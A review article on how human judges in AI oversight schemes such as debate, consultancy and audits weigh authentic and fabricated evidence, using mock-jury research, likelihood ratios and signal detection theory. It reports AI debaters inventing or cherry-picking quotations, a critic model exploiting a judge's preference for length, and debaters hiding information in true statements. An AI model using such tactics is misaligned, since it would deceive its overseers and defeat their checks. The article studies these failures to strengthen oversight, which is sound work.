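# How human judges weigh authentic and fabricated evidence when overseeing AI

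## What human overseers are shown and the two ways they can go wrong

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not fully check unaided. In several of these methods, a person makes the final decision based on evidence that the AI systems supplied. That person can accept fabricated evidence or reject authentic evidence. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, often with people playing jurors, but AI oversight researchers have so far studied them less.

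Suppose a judge must decide whether the captain in a science fiction story turned the ship around because the air was running out or because the captain feared what lay ahead. The judge has not read the story and is not allowed to. Two debaters have read it, and each argues for one answer. The debater who blames the air supply quotes the line "The gauge had read empty since Tuesday." The line is strong evidence if it is in the story and worthless if the debater made it up, but the judge cannot tell which by looking at it.

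*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied debates in which debaters quoted from a story to a judge. Nineteen people at New York University served as both debaters and judges. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and by the end of an average debate the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. Software highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow, so judges knew the highlighted lines came from the story. Without the highlighting, judges would have trouble telling whether a quotation was real.

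### What each protocol puts in front of the judge

The captain's case is an example of debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Michael and colleagues mostly used human debaters as stand-ins for the AI systems. The judge sees the debaters' arguments and any excerpts they choose to reveal, and can check one speech against the other. Some debates have no source text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model debate little-known scientific and technological developments in three short turns each, without a hidden source text. Their judges had only the transcript and their own prior beliefs.

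In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. That answer may be wrong, and in most experiments the researchers assign a wrong one half the time. The adviser supplies all the evidence, and the judge tests it mainly by asking questions. Consultancy began as an artificial baseline, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Their standard for evidence is demanding, since a check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model replies. A request for clarification may guide the next check, but a fluent reply to it is not evidence for the claim.

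In critique, an AI system points out flaws in an output to help a person judge it. The evidence is an alleged flaw, such as a bug on a particular line of a program, and the judge usually has access to the program. This helps because, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) notes, it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. Verifying still takes effort, though, and a judge short of time or expertise may accept the critic's claim without checking it.

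An audit is an examination of an AI system's records, behaviour or internals by people asked to reach a finding about it, such as whether it went beyond its instructions. The evidence includes logs, transcripts of test sessions and measurements of activity inside the model. Auditors produce some of this themselves. The rest comes from the developer or the audited system, which may have written its own logs and may explain its own conduct. Auditors can rerun tests or compare records, but agreement between two records proves little if the same system wrote both. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list auditing among the stages of AI training and supervision that depend on human judgement, and call the cognitive and social side of those judgements "strikingly under-examined".

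### Authenticity, strength and omission

The judge who reads the line about the gauge has three separate things to work out, and it is easy to run them together.

The evidence shown to an overseer may be authentic or fabricated. Authentic evidence is what it is presented as, such as a quotation that appears in the source or a log entry that records what happened. Fabricated evidence has been invented or altered, intentionally or not, and presented as authentic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that were not there, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Those false reports are fabricated evidence even if nothing in the models resembles a wish to deceive.

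An authentic item can be strong evidence or almost none. A line that is in the story might describe a fuel gauge, or its speaker might be a crew member with a motive to lie. How much the line should move the judge depends on how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

People can misjudge the strength of evidence even when none of it is fabricated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and named the culprit. The researchers told the AI debaters not to invent facts, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring claim. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the true culprit and sometimes the other. Although the underlying story stayed the same, verdicts moved towards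 the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure probably overstates the effect of rhetoric somewhat, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and the longer speeches added a supporting reason as well as length.

A judge can also be misled by what they have not seen. Suppose the next sentence of the story reads, "Nobody had bothered to fix it in years." A debater who quotes only the first sentence has offered selective evidence, meaning authentic items chosen so that the judge does not see what tells against them. Yellow highlighting does not help here, because the quoted line is genuine. Debate is supposed to deal with this by giving the opponent a reason to quote the next sentence, but consultancy has no opponent. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their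 human consultancies and found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Yet consultants revealed more new quoted text per round than the two debaters in a debate combined, about 402 characters against 362, so a large amount of genuine quotation is a poor sign of candour.

An opposing debater may not fix all of this either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce the right verdict and keep every report locally accurate while still letting the debaters choose which further information reaches the judge and how the judge interprets it.

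### False acceptance and wrongful discounting

False acceptance means treating fabricated evidence as authentic. The debater invents the line about the gauge, the judge believes it, and the air supply wins. In wrongful discounting the line is really in the story, but the judge suspects a trick and gives it less weight than it deserves, or none. (A judge whom selective evidence misleads has committed neither error in the strict sense, since every accepted item was authentic. The mistake lies in treating the sample as the whole.)

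An adversary can deliberately induce wrongful discounting, even though it may seem like the safer error because it comes from excessive caution. In some of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the dishonest debater had persuaded the judge that the honest one was lying. When judges know that evidence can be fabricated, a debater can easily use an accusation of fabrication as a tactic.

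Their consultancy results suggest that the balance between the two errors can depend on the adviser. Skilled human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right in 87% of cases where it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% where it argued for the right one, so they rejected correct advice about a quarter of the time. Some of those rejections may have been wrongful discounting, since the researchers suggest that doubt about the AI's credibility may linger when nobody has caught it in a lie. Others may have been reasonable, because GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human consultants did, and a fair-minded judge could have found its case poorly supported.

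Stricter checking usually reduces one error but increases the other. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for whole claims, using the example of an organiser who checks whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by testing requirements picked at random and rejecting the schedule at the first failure. In an illustrative case with 20 requirements, a bad schedule violates exactly one, and the organiser misreads a sound entry as a conflict 2% of the time. With ten random checks, the organiser misses the real conflict 60% of the time and rejects a good schedule 18% of the time. With thirty checks, the organiser misses the conflict only 21% of the time but rejects a good schedule 45% of the time.

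A judge who becomes more suspicious of all quotations accepts fewer fabricated ones but also rejects more genuine ones. This is a change in response bias, the judge's overall readiness to accept or reject items. Only better discrimination, the ability to tell authentic items from fabricated ones, reduces both errors. Debate experiments usually report the percentage of correct verdicts, which cannot separate response bias from discrimination. A judge may believe a fabricated quotation, or dismiss a genuine one, and still pick the right answer because of something else in the transcript.

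### Why a juror resembles an overseer, and where the likeness fails

To see either error directly, an experimenter has to know which items are authentic and vary them on purpose. Psychologists' standard tool for this is the mock jury, a group of research participants who decide a simulated case in which the experimenter controls the evidence. For example, two groups might read the same burglary case, with a fingerprint match included in only one version. The difference in their verdicts shows how much weight the match carried. Real trials seldom allow such a comparison, though simulated cases also have limits.

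Jurors are in a similar position to overseers. They are usually lay people, they hear from parties who want a particular verdict, and they did not see the events and cannot go back to look. Liu and colleagues' participants, who heard two accusers and then named a culprit in a story they had not read, were effectively mock jurors. Michael and colleagues also draw the comparison with litigation. They note critics' complaints that its outcomes depend on the skill of the advocates, that each side can surprise the other with hidden evidence, and that hostile versions of the facts may distort them. They suggest that using the same model on both sides could remove the difference in skill, but they leave open whether weighing two hostile accounts leads to the truth in the long run.

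Courts and oversight experiments also differ in smaller ways. Jurors deliberate together, while the judge in an oversight experiment usually works alone. This may matter less than expected, since accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after) when Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate for three to ten minutes. Courts also tell jurors not to do their own research, whereas an overseer may be free to search the web, though this protects against error less than it seems to. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

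Three other differences seem more serious, and they concern whoever supplies the evidence. An AI system can produce evidence with almost no effort, a hundred plausible quotations as easily as one. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* (2026) reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, has warned that fabrication which once took specialist skill may now be within reach of an ordinary litigant. Jurors' sense of how often documents are forged comes from a time when forging them was hard.

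An AI system also faces no penalty for perjury, whereas a witness who lies risks prison and a lawyer who lies risks a career. Voudouris and colleagues observe that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. The original proposal for AI debate, from 2018, included a substitute penalty, under which the judge should vote against any debater caught in a lie. This rule works only when the judge spots the lie, which judges may not be able to do. Michael and colleagues dropped it because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, though their judges tended to punish obvious lies anyway.

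Finally, developers can train an AI system against the judge's verdicts. A human forger may face a given jury only once, but a system in training can try thousands of arguments and keep whatever wins, so it can learn to exploit mistakes that judges make regularly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error in the training signal as a problem in its own right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker AI model. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured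 long critiques. The researchers think that models in these roles will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a system would find a human judge's weak points, and neither can mock-jury research, where nobody optimises the evidence against the jurors over thousands of rounds.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, recognized early that questions like these were about people. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that social scientists run debates with humans in every role to test whether honesty wins for a given task and judge. They insisted that the judge must have something to check, since it is useless to debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw. In their own prototype, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each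 could reveal one true pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, but they distrusted the result, partly because a judge could expose a human liar by asking both players to list details quickly, whereas an AI system would have no trouble lying at that speed.

Irving and Askell also described the judge they feared most, one with enough confirmation bias to accept misleading evidence gladly and then refuse to hear why it is wrong. That judge makes both errors, and debate would reward the system that exploited them. Michael and colleagues' debates between people are close to the experiment Irving and Askell asked for. The wider collaboration has been slow to develop. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, still describes cognitive science's role in developing frontier AI as limited.

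## Formal models of what possibly fabricated evidence is worth

A judge who reads "The gauge had read empty since Tuesday" has to give the line some weight without trusting it completely. The judge can calculate exactly how much weight it deserves if they can put numbers on a few things. Even a small risk of fabrication greatly reduces that weight.

### The likelihood ratio of a line that the debater may have invented

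A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the judge multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the judge starts at even odds, a ratio of 900 raises the probability of the claim to 99.9%.

Suppose the claim is that the captain turned round because the air was running out. Let *a* be the chance that the story contains a line supporting the claim if the claim is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. Let *f* be the chance that the debater invents such a line when the story has none.

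If the claim is true, the judge can come to see a line in two ways. Either the story contains one and the debater quotes it, which has probability *a*, or the story contains none and the debater makes one up, which has probability (1 − *a*)*f*. The same reasoning for a false claim gives *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.001, a true claim nearly always leaves such a line in the story and a false one almost never does. The ratio is 900 with a debater who never invents anything, but only about 18 with one who invents a line one time in twenty when there is nothing to quote. The numerator barely changes (0.900 to 0.905), but the denominator grows about fiftyfold, because when the claim is false the story almost always lacks the line and the debater has a chance to invent one.

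The ratio can never exceed 1/*f*. With *f* at 0.05, no line this debater quotes can be worth more than 20, however damning it looks. A judge who began at 100 to 1 against the claim would move to 9 to 1 in favour after a line worth 900, but would still be more than 5 to 1 against after a line worth 18. If the debater quotes no line, the odds on the claim should still fall about tenfold whatever *f* is, because in this model the debater is equally likely to refrain from inventing one whether the claim is true or false.

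### Laboratory error in DNA evidence

Forensic scientists met the same problem with a more innocent cause. When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the suspect may be the source, or may share the profile by coincidence, or the laboratory may have made a mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, combined the two innocent explanations into one likelihood ratio:

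1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

RMP is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile. FPP is the false positive probability, the chance that the laboratory reports a match between samples that do not match. The formula is the same as the one for the debater's line, with *a* = 1, *b* = RMP and *f* = FPP. Here *a* is 1 because a suspect who left the sample must match it. The formula also assumes that the laboratory never misses a true match.

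Their figures show that the larger of the two risks, coincidence or a false positive, can almost entirely determine how much a match is worth. Suppose police find a suspect by searching a databank and have almost no other evidence, so that before the test the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the suspect being the source of the sample. The profile occurs in one person in a billion. If laboratories never erred, a reported match would make the odds a million to one in favour. With a false positive probability of 1 in 10,000, the odds are only 10 to 1 in favour. At 1 in 1,000 they are even, and at 1 in 100 they are 10 to 1 against. If the profile is more common, found in one person in a thousand, raising the false positive probability from zero to 1 in 10,000 barely changes the odds, because coincidence was already the larger risk.

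Courts at the time paid attention to the wrong number. Many of them refused to admit a DNA match without a scientifically accepted random match probability, but Thompson and colleagues knew of none that had rejected one for lack of data on false positives. They blamed this partly on a mistake they named the false positive fallacy: someone hears that a laboratory wrongly declares a match 1% of the time and concludes that a reported match is 99% likely to be real. If the prior odds of a match are 1 to 1,000, the true figure is below 10%. (Jurors given both error rates also tend not to combine them properly.)

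In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, partly on a false DNA match, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

Repeating a test helps less when the same error can affect both results. Two independent tests that each give a false positive 1% of the time would both do so only once in 10,000. But a second test will not catch contamination from before the sample was divided, and an analyst may misread the same mixture twice. Quotations from one debater have a similar weakness. Suppose the 5% risk of fabrication comes from one debater in twenty who invents any quotation that would help their case, while the other nineteen never invent anything. A single quotation is still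 worth about 18, but two different quotations from the same debater are together worth only about 16, because the second does nothing to settle whether the debater invents them.

The overseer is worse off than the juror in one respect, because a debater can choose what to fabricate, whereas a laboratory doesn't choose its errors. The debater will presumably choose something impressive, so *f* may be highest for the lines that would be strongest if they were real.

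### Adding an opponent who exposes fabrications

If an opponent exposes 90% of the invented lines and the judge disregards any line the opponent discredits, an invented line reaches the verdict with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05. The ratio for a surviving line then rises to about 150.

This assumes that the opponent never convinces the judge with a false accusation, although some opponents did in Michael and colleagues' debates. If false accusations also remove half of the genuine lines, the ratio for a surviving line falls to about 82.

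| Situation | Chance that a line survives if the claim is true | Chance that a line survives if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fabrication | 0.900 | 0.001 | 900 |
| Debater invents a line 5% of the time | 0.905 | 0.051 | 18 |
| Opponent exposes 90% of inventions | 0.901 | 0.006 | 150 |
| Opponent also discredits half of genuine lines | 0.451 | 0.005 | 82 |

Even an unscrupulous opponent raises the ratio for surviving lines from 18 to 82, but its false accusations mean that a true claim reaches the judge without its supporting line more than half the time. The accused lines are also still evidence. In this example, an accused line is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, because true claims produce so many genuine lines for the opponent to attack. A judge who gives accused lines no weight is therefore, on average, committing wrongful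 discounting. If the opponent discredited 90% of genuine lines as well as 90% of invented ones, an accusation would carry no information and the ratio for surviving lines would return to 18.

All these figures rest on four assumptions that a real debate could easily break. The first is that the debater quotes a genuine line whenever there is one and does not invent a better one. The second is that the opponent attacks lines equally well whether the claim is true or false. The third is that the judge knows *a*, *b* and *f*, at least roughly. The fourth, probably the least realistic, is that *f* is the same whichever answer is right. A debater defending a falsehood may be more willing to invent a line. If *f* is 0.05 when the claim is true but 0.2 when it is false, and nobody objects, the ratio is about 4.5.

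### Carrying doubt about a source through to the conclusion

The general theory behind these calculations comes from the study of legal evidence. The psychologist David Schum and his colleagues worked out the mathematics of what they called cascaded inference, which is reasoning with one or more uncertain steps between what the judge can observe and what the judge must decide. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, begin by distinguishing a witness's statement that the defendant was at the scene from the defendant's actually being there, a distinction they think earlier writers had often missed. The juror observes only the statement and must infer from it whether the defendant was there, and then whether the defendant is guilty.

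A tempting shortcut is to decide whether to believe the witness and then, having decided, reason as though the matter were settled. Cascaded inference carries the doubt all the way through. Let *h* be the chance that the witness reports the event if it happened, and *f* the chance that the witness reports it if it did not. If neither depends on guilt, the likelihood ratio of the statement is

(*a*(*h* − *f*) + *f*) / (*b*(*h* − *f*) + *f*)

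where *a* and *b* are now the chances of the event itself given guilt and innocence. With *h* = 1 this becomes the formula for the debater's line. The opponent who exposes 90% of fabrications and discredits half of the genuine lines corresponds to *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.005. Thompson and colleagues derived their DNA formula by the same method and credit Schum for it.

Schum and Martin show that the value of testimony depends on how rare the reported event is, as well as on how strongly the event points to guilt. Testimony about a rarer event needs a more credible source to carry the same weight. An event with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 under the two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 4, and so does an event with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. But if the witness never misses the event and wrongly reports it 5% of the time, the ratio for the testimony falls to about 3 for the more common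 event and about 1.5 for the rarer one.

A chain of inference is also no stronger than its weakest step, and if each step depends only on the next one up, the position of the weakest step doesn't matter. So even a perfectly authenticated quotation is of little use to a judge if it only weakly supports the answer.

The full version of their formula lets *h* and *f* depend on whether the defendant is guilty, and small differences there have large effects. A source's conduct can therefore be evidence in itself. Damaging testimony from a friend of the defendant is worth more than the same testimony from a neutral witness. A witness's silence, or a party's failure to produce a document, can under some conditions be more informative to a juror than direct testimony. An overseer might similarly ask why an adviser who has the whole story has not quoted the passage that would settle the matter.

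Schum and Martin also tested whether people reason this way. When participants weighed a body of testimony as a whole, they often double-counted evidence if two witnesses reported the same event, and sometimes treated a contradiction as support. These inconsistencies disappeared when the researchers asked for small judgements about each step and combined the answers with the formulas. That is encouraging for any oversight scheme that breaks a decision into parts, though they caution that there is no undisputed standard for how well people should do at such tasks.

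### Discrimination and response bias

Likelihood ratios describe what evidence is worth, while psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well a particular judge tells authentic evidence from fabricated evidence. The theory assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of authenticity, which varies from item to item but is stronger on average for authentic ones. The judge accepts an item when this impression passes a threshold.

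Two numbers then describe the judge. Let *A* be the proportion of authentic items that the judge accepts, and *F* the proportion of fabricated ones (a different quantity from *f*, the chance that a debater invents something). The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination is

*d′* = *z*(*A*) − *z*(*F*)

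and response bias is

*c* = −(*z*(*A*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

A *d′* of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The judge leans towards accepting items when *c* is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of someone who says yes to 93.32% of real signals and 30.85% of false ones, and so has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of −0.5.

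Suppose now that judges accept 80% of authentic quotations and 40% of fabricated ones. After the experimenter warns them that some quotations are fake, they accept 65% and 25%. (These figures are made up, and the effects of real warnings would have to be tested.) The warning has mostly just made the judges more suspicious of both kinds of quotation, though it looks like a success because they now believe far fewer fabrications.

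| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic items accepted | 80% | 65% |
| Fabricated items accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy if half the items are fabricated | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 5% are fabricated | 79% | 65.5% |

If half the items are fabricated, the warning leaves overall accuracy unchanged because judges gain as much on fabricated items as they lose on authentic ones. If only 5% are fabricated, the same warning lowers accuracy substantially. Out of 1,000 items, it prevents between seven and eight false acceptances and causes about 142 extra rejections of authentic items, or 19 for each false acceptance prevented. That could still be worthwhile where a single false acceptance would be disastrous. Making half the items fake is convenient for an experiment, but it would completely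 hide this loss of accuracy.

A judge who had really improved at telling authentic items from fabricated ones might still accept 80% of the authentic items but only 25% of the fabricated ones. This judge would have a *d′* of 1.52 and would be more accurate at either rate of fabrication.

Percentage correct can be a misleading measure of ability even when half the items are fake. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One gets 84% right and the other 74%, but they are equally good at telling old faces from new, each with a *d′* of 2. The second person has a lower threshold for calling a face familiar, and accepts 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones. In the 1940s, radiologists found that they disagreed about the same X-rays. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this was partly because they used different thresholds,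 and that radiologists later learned to read all the images with a lenient threshold and then re-read the suspicious ones with a strict one. They also cite research showing that the way a court defines "reasonable doubt" changes jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

The same measures apply to the person who supplies the evidence, and Schum and Martin used them on witnesses. A report from a poor observer who is reluctant to give it can be worth as much as one from a sharp observer who is eager to give it. If we treat Stanislaw and Todorov's case as a sharp but eager witness, the report is about 3 times as probable when the event happened as when it didn't. For a witness with a *d′* of only 1 but a strict threshold (*c* = 1), the report is about 4.6 times as probable. But this witness fails to report most of the events that happen.

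*d′* is independent of bias only if the judge's impressions of authentic and fabricated items follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. Having judges rate their confidence on a scale solves this problem, because the ratings show how acceptance of both kinds of item changes together as the threshold moves. In oversight, fabrications might well vary more than genuine items do, ranging from clumsy to perfect. A drop in *d′* as small as the one after the warning could occur just because the assumption is slightly off.

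*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who must notice inaccurate or unfair outputs. These overseers assess the system's output itself, whereas the judge in a debate has to assess the evidence offered for an answer.

### A checker who makes mistakes

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires a value for *f*, and a judge facing a capable AI system has no obvious way to get one. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by making no assumption about the system's honesty. They build on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may say anything. They replace the verifier of the classical theory, an algorithm that makes no mistakes, with a person.

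Consider one check on a claim, such as comparing two entries in a schedule. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that the check, done correctly, passes a false claim. Let *r* be a lower limit on the chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes, so a false claim gets through with probability at most

1 − *r*(1 − *q*)

Each passed check multiplies a running total by the inverse of this number, starting from 1. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts only when the total reaches 20. The total works rather like a likelihood ratio with the most favourable false claim in the denominator, but it is not the probability that the claim is true. The 5% limit holds however the AI system adapts its answers, even if the checks are not independent.

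The guarantee for true claims weakens with every extra check. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Together, these two results can make a review unworkable. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that accepting at the 5% level takes more than 300 passed checks. With that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule that meets every requirement is close to zero.

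Better checks can make the idea work. In the most favourable example, a person has to verify the product of two large matrices. Multiplying them again would be a perfect test if done without error, but it is laborious, and the person is assumed to get it right 93.8% of the time. A false result could then be accepted with probability 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. The person could instead use a short randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating it five times lowers the risk of false acceptance to 3.3%, while a correct product still passes at least 91.1% of the time. The comparison depends on assumptions about mental effort that nobody has measured, and the full multiplication would also meet the target if its assumed difficulty were halved.

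*r* is harder to establish because it has to hold at every point in the conversation and against every possible system, including one that gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that is difficult to check. Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over participants does not establish this. Confirming what a source contains also does not show that the source is right.

The paper reports no experiments with human participants, but its simulations, in which one language model questioned another, give a rough idea of how much discrimination can vary. On 198 graduate-level science questions, a small verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 67% of a stronger model's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. Treating these as *A* and *F* gives a *d′* of about 1.5. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 25% of the correct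 answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a *d′* slightly below zero, which means it could no longer tell good answers from bad. The verifier wasn't carrying out the checks that the theory requires, so this result doesn't contradict the theorems, but it does suggest that a judge's *d′* on easy cases is a poor guide to hard ones.

### Choosing among true statements

Nothing so far protects the judge from selective evidence. In the likelihood ratio, *b* was the chance that the story contains a suitable line when the claim is false. Suppose that any one line has a 0.001 chance of seeming to fit by accident, and that the debater can search 200 lines for one. The chance of finding at least one is then about 18%, and the ratio falls from 900 to about 5 even if the debater fabricates nothing.

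*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* extends this to debates in which the judge reaches the right verdict. In its example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and deserves to win. But the debater can win with many different sets of facts, and may pick those that also suggest the owners neglected maintenance, a question the judge was not asked to decide.

Holland, Zhu and Xue use an existing formal model of debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater states the probability that the next digit is a 1. A cross-examiner can dispute that probability, and the judge then checks that single step by sampling. Because sampling is never exact, the judge has to tolerate small discrepancies. A debater who knows some hidden fact can therefore raise every stated probability slightly if the fact is true and lower it slightly if the fact is false. If the adjustment is small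 enough, it changes the debater's chance of winning by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. But information about the hidden fact accumulates in the transcript, at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the adjustment, until the transcript reveals much of the hidden information.

A debater doesn't have to distort the truth if several correct answers are available. In another of their examples, a program must find any marked entry in a long list. If three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, the position of the entry it returns is a clue to which half has more. A program that deliberately favours one half can send a message while giving only correct answers.

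Their partial remedy lets the cross-examiner challenge a pattern of figures as well as a single figure. If the debater's figures have drifted in one direction over recent steps, the judge can average the discrepancies across those steps. Averaging over 100 steps reveals a drift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single step. In the case they analyse, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shades the figures by more than the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and shading below the limit still goes undetected.

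A human judge applying this check would ask whether a debater's true statements all favor the same conclusion about something outside the question. It is unclear how well people could do that. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* measures the information a transcript contains, whether or not the reader notices it, so its theorems don't establish how far a real judge's beliefs would move.

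## Mock-jury experiments on the weight of forensic evidence

The formulas give the weight that evidence deserves, but people may give it more or less. Forensic testimony is useful for studying this gap because the expert often states the strength of the evidence as a number, which experimenters can compare with how much jurors change their beliefs. The evidence in these experiments is usually authentic, so the main danger is wrongful discounting. Mock jurors tend to change their beliefs less than the expert's number justifies. Some of that caution is reasonable, since the number usually doesn't account for laboratory mistakes or planted evidence. But jurors can give too much weight to results from a laboratory that makes many mistakes.

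### Measuring the weight that jurors give

Researchers usually ask mock jurors for the odds of guilt before and after they hear the forensic evidence, then divide the second answer by the first. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, call the result the effective likelihood ratio. For a juror who goes from 10 to 1 against guilt to 2 to 1 in favour, it is 20. If the expert gave a likelihood ratio of 1,000, that juror gave the evidence far less weight than the expert's figure implies.

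Lawyers were arguing about how jurors would weigh forensic statistics before psychologists had much data. In 1970 Finkelstein and Fairley argued that jurors would give them too little weight unless someone taught jurors Bayes' rule. Laurence Tribe replied a year later that jurors would mistake the chance of a coincidental match for the chance that the defendant was innocent. For a time, the Minnesota Supreme Court kept such statistics out of trials.

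The early experiments mostly supported Finkelstein and Fairley's view that jurors underuse statistical evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987), for example, found a general tendency to do so. But Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, point out that the first researchers calculated their benchmark as if laboratories never made mistakes. A juror who suspected laboratory mistakes would look irrationally cautious against that benchmark.

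Later researchers allowed for laboratory error but asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100, which limits how large a change of mind jurors can report. If a juror answers in whole numbers between 1 and 99, the effective likelihood ratio cannot exceed 9,801, or 99 if the juror starts at 50. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris gave members of an Illinois jury pool a match with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 on the expert's figures, more than jurors could report with whole numbers in that range.

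### Jurors given two error rates

Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, examined how jurors use separate probabilities for a coincidental DNA match and a laboratory error. Participants did not combine the two probabilities correctly, and they generally gave the match less weight than Bayes' theorem would. Their existing beliefs about laboratory mistakes and deliberate tampering also affected that weight. The researchers proposed two descriptions of jurors, and their results supported both. In the error-based description jurors get the arithmetic wrong, and in the expectancy-based one they judge a test result in light of what they already believe about such tests.

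Someone else can help jurors and overseers by doing the arithmetic for them, but a prior belief that laboratories sometimes tamper with samples isn't an arithmetical mistake, and it may be correct.

Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with members of a county jury pool in California. They varied the probability that the laboratory would falsely report a match and compared participants' judgements of guilt with Bayesian values. On average, the judgements roughly matched those values, and participants were less inclined to convict when the risk of a false report was higher.

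Jurors gave the match too much weight, however, when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match. In the jury-pool experiment, a random person had a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing the DNA profile. But if a laboratory reports a false match one time in 100, a reported match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by at most 100, however rare the profile. Perhaps some jurors understood that laboratories make mistakes but were still swayed by the one-in-a-trillion figure.

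### The weak evidence effect

In the same year, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) reported in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* that mock jurors were far too cautious. In their first experiment, 494 undergraduates and online workers read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert had compared the defendant's shoe with a shoeprint. Some read that the evidence was 4.5, 450 or 495,000 times more likely if the shoe had made the print. Others read that the evidence gave "weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support.

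Participants changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' theorem required. Those who saw the figure 450 gave the evidence more weight than those who saw 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450.

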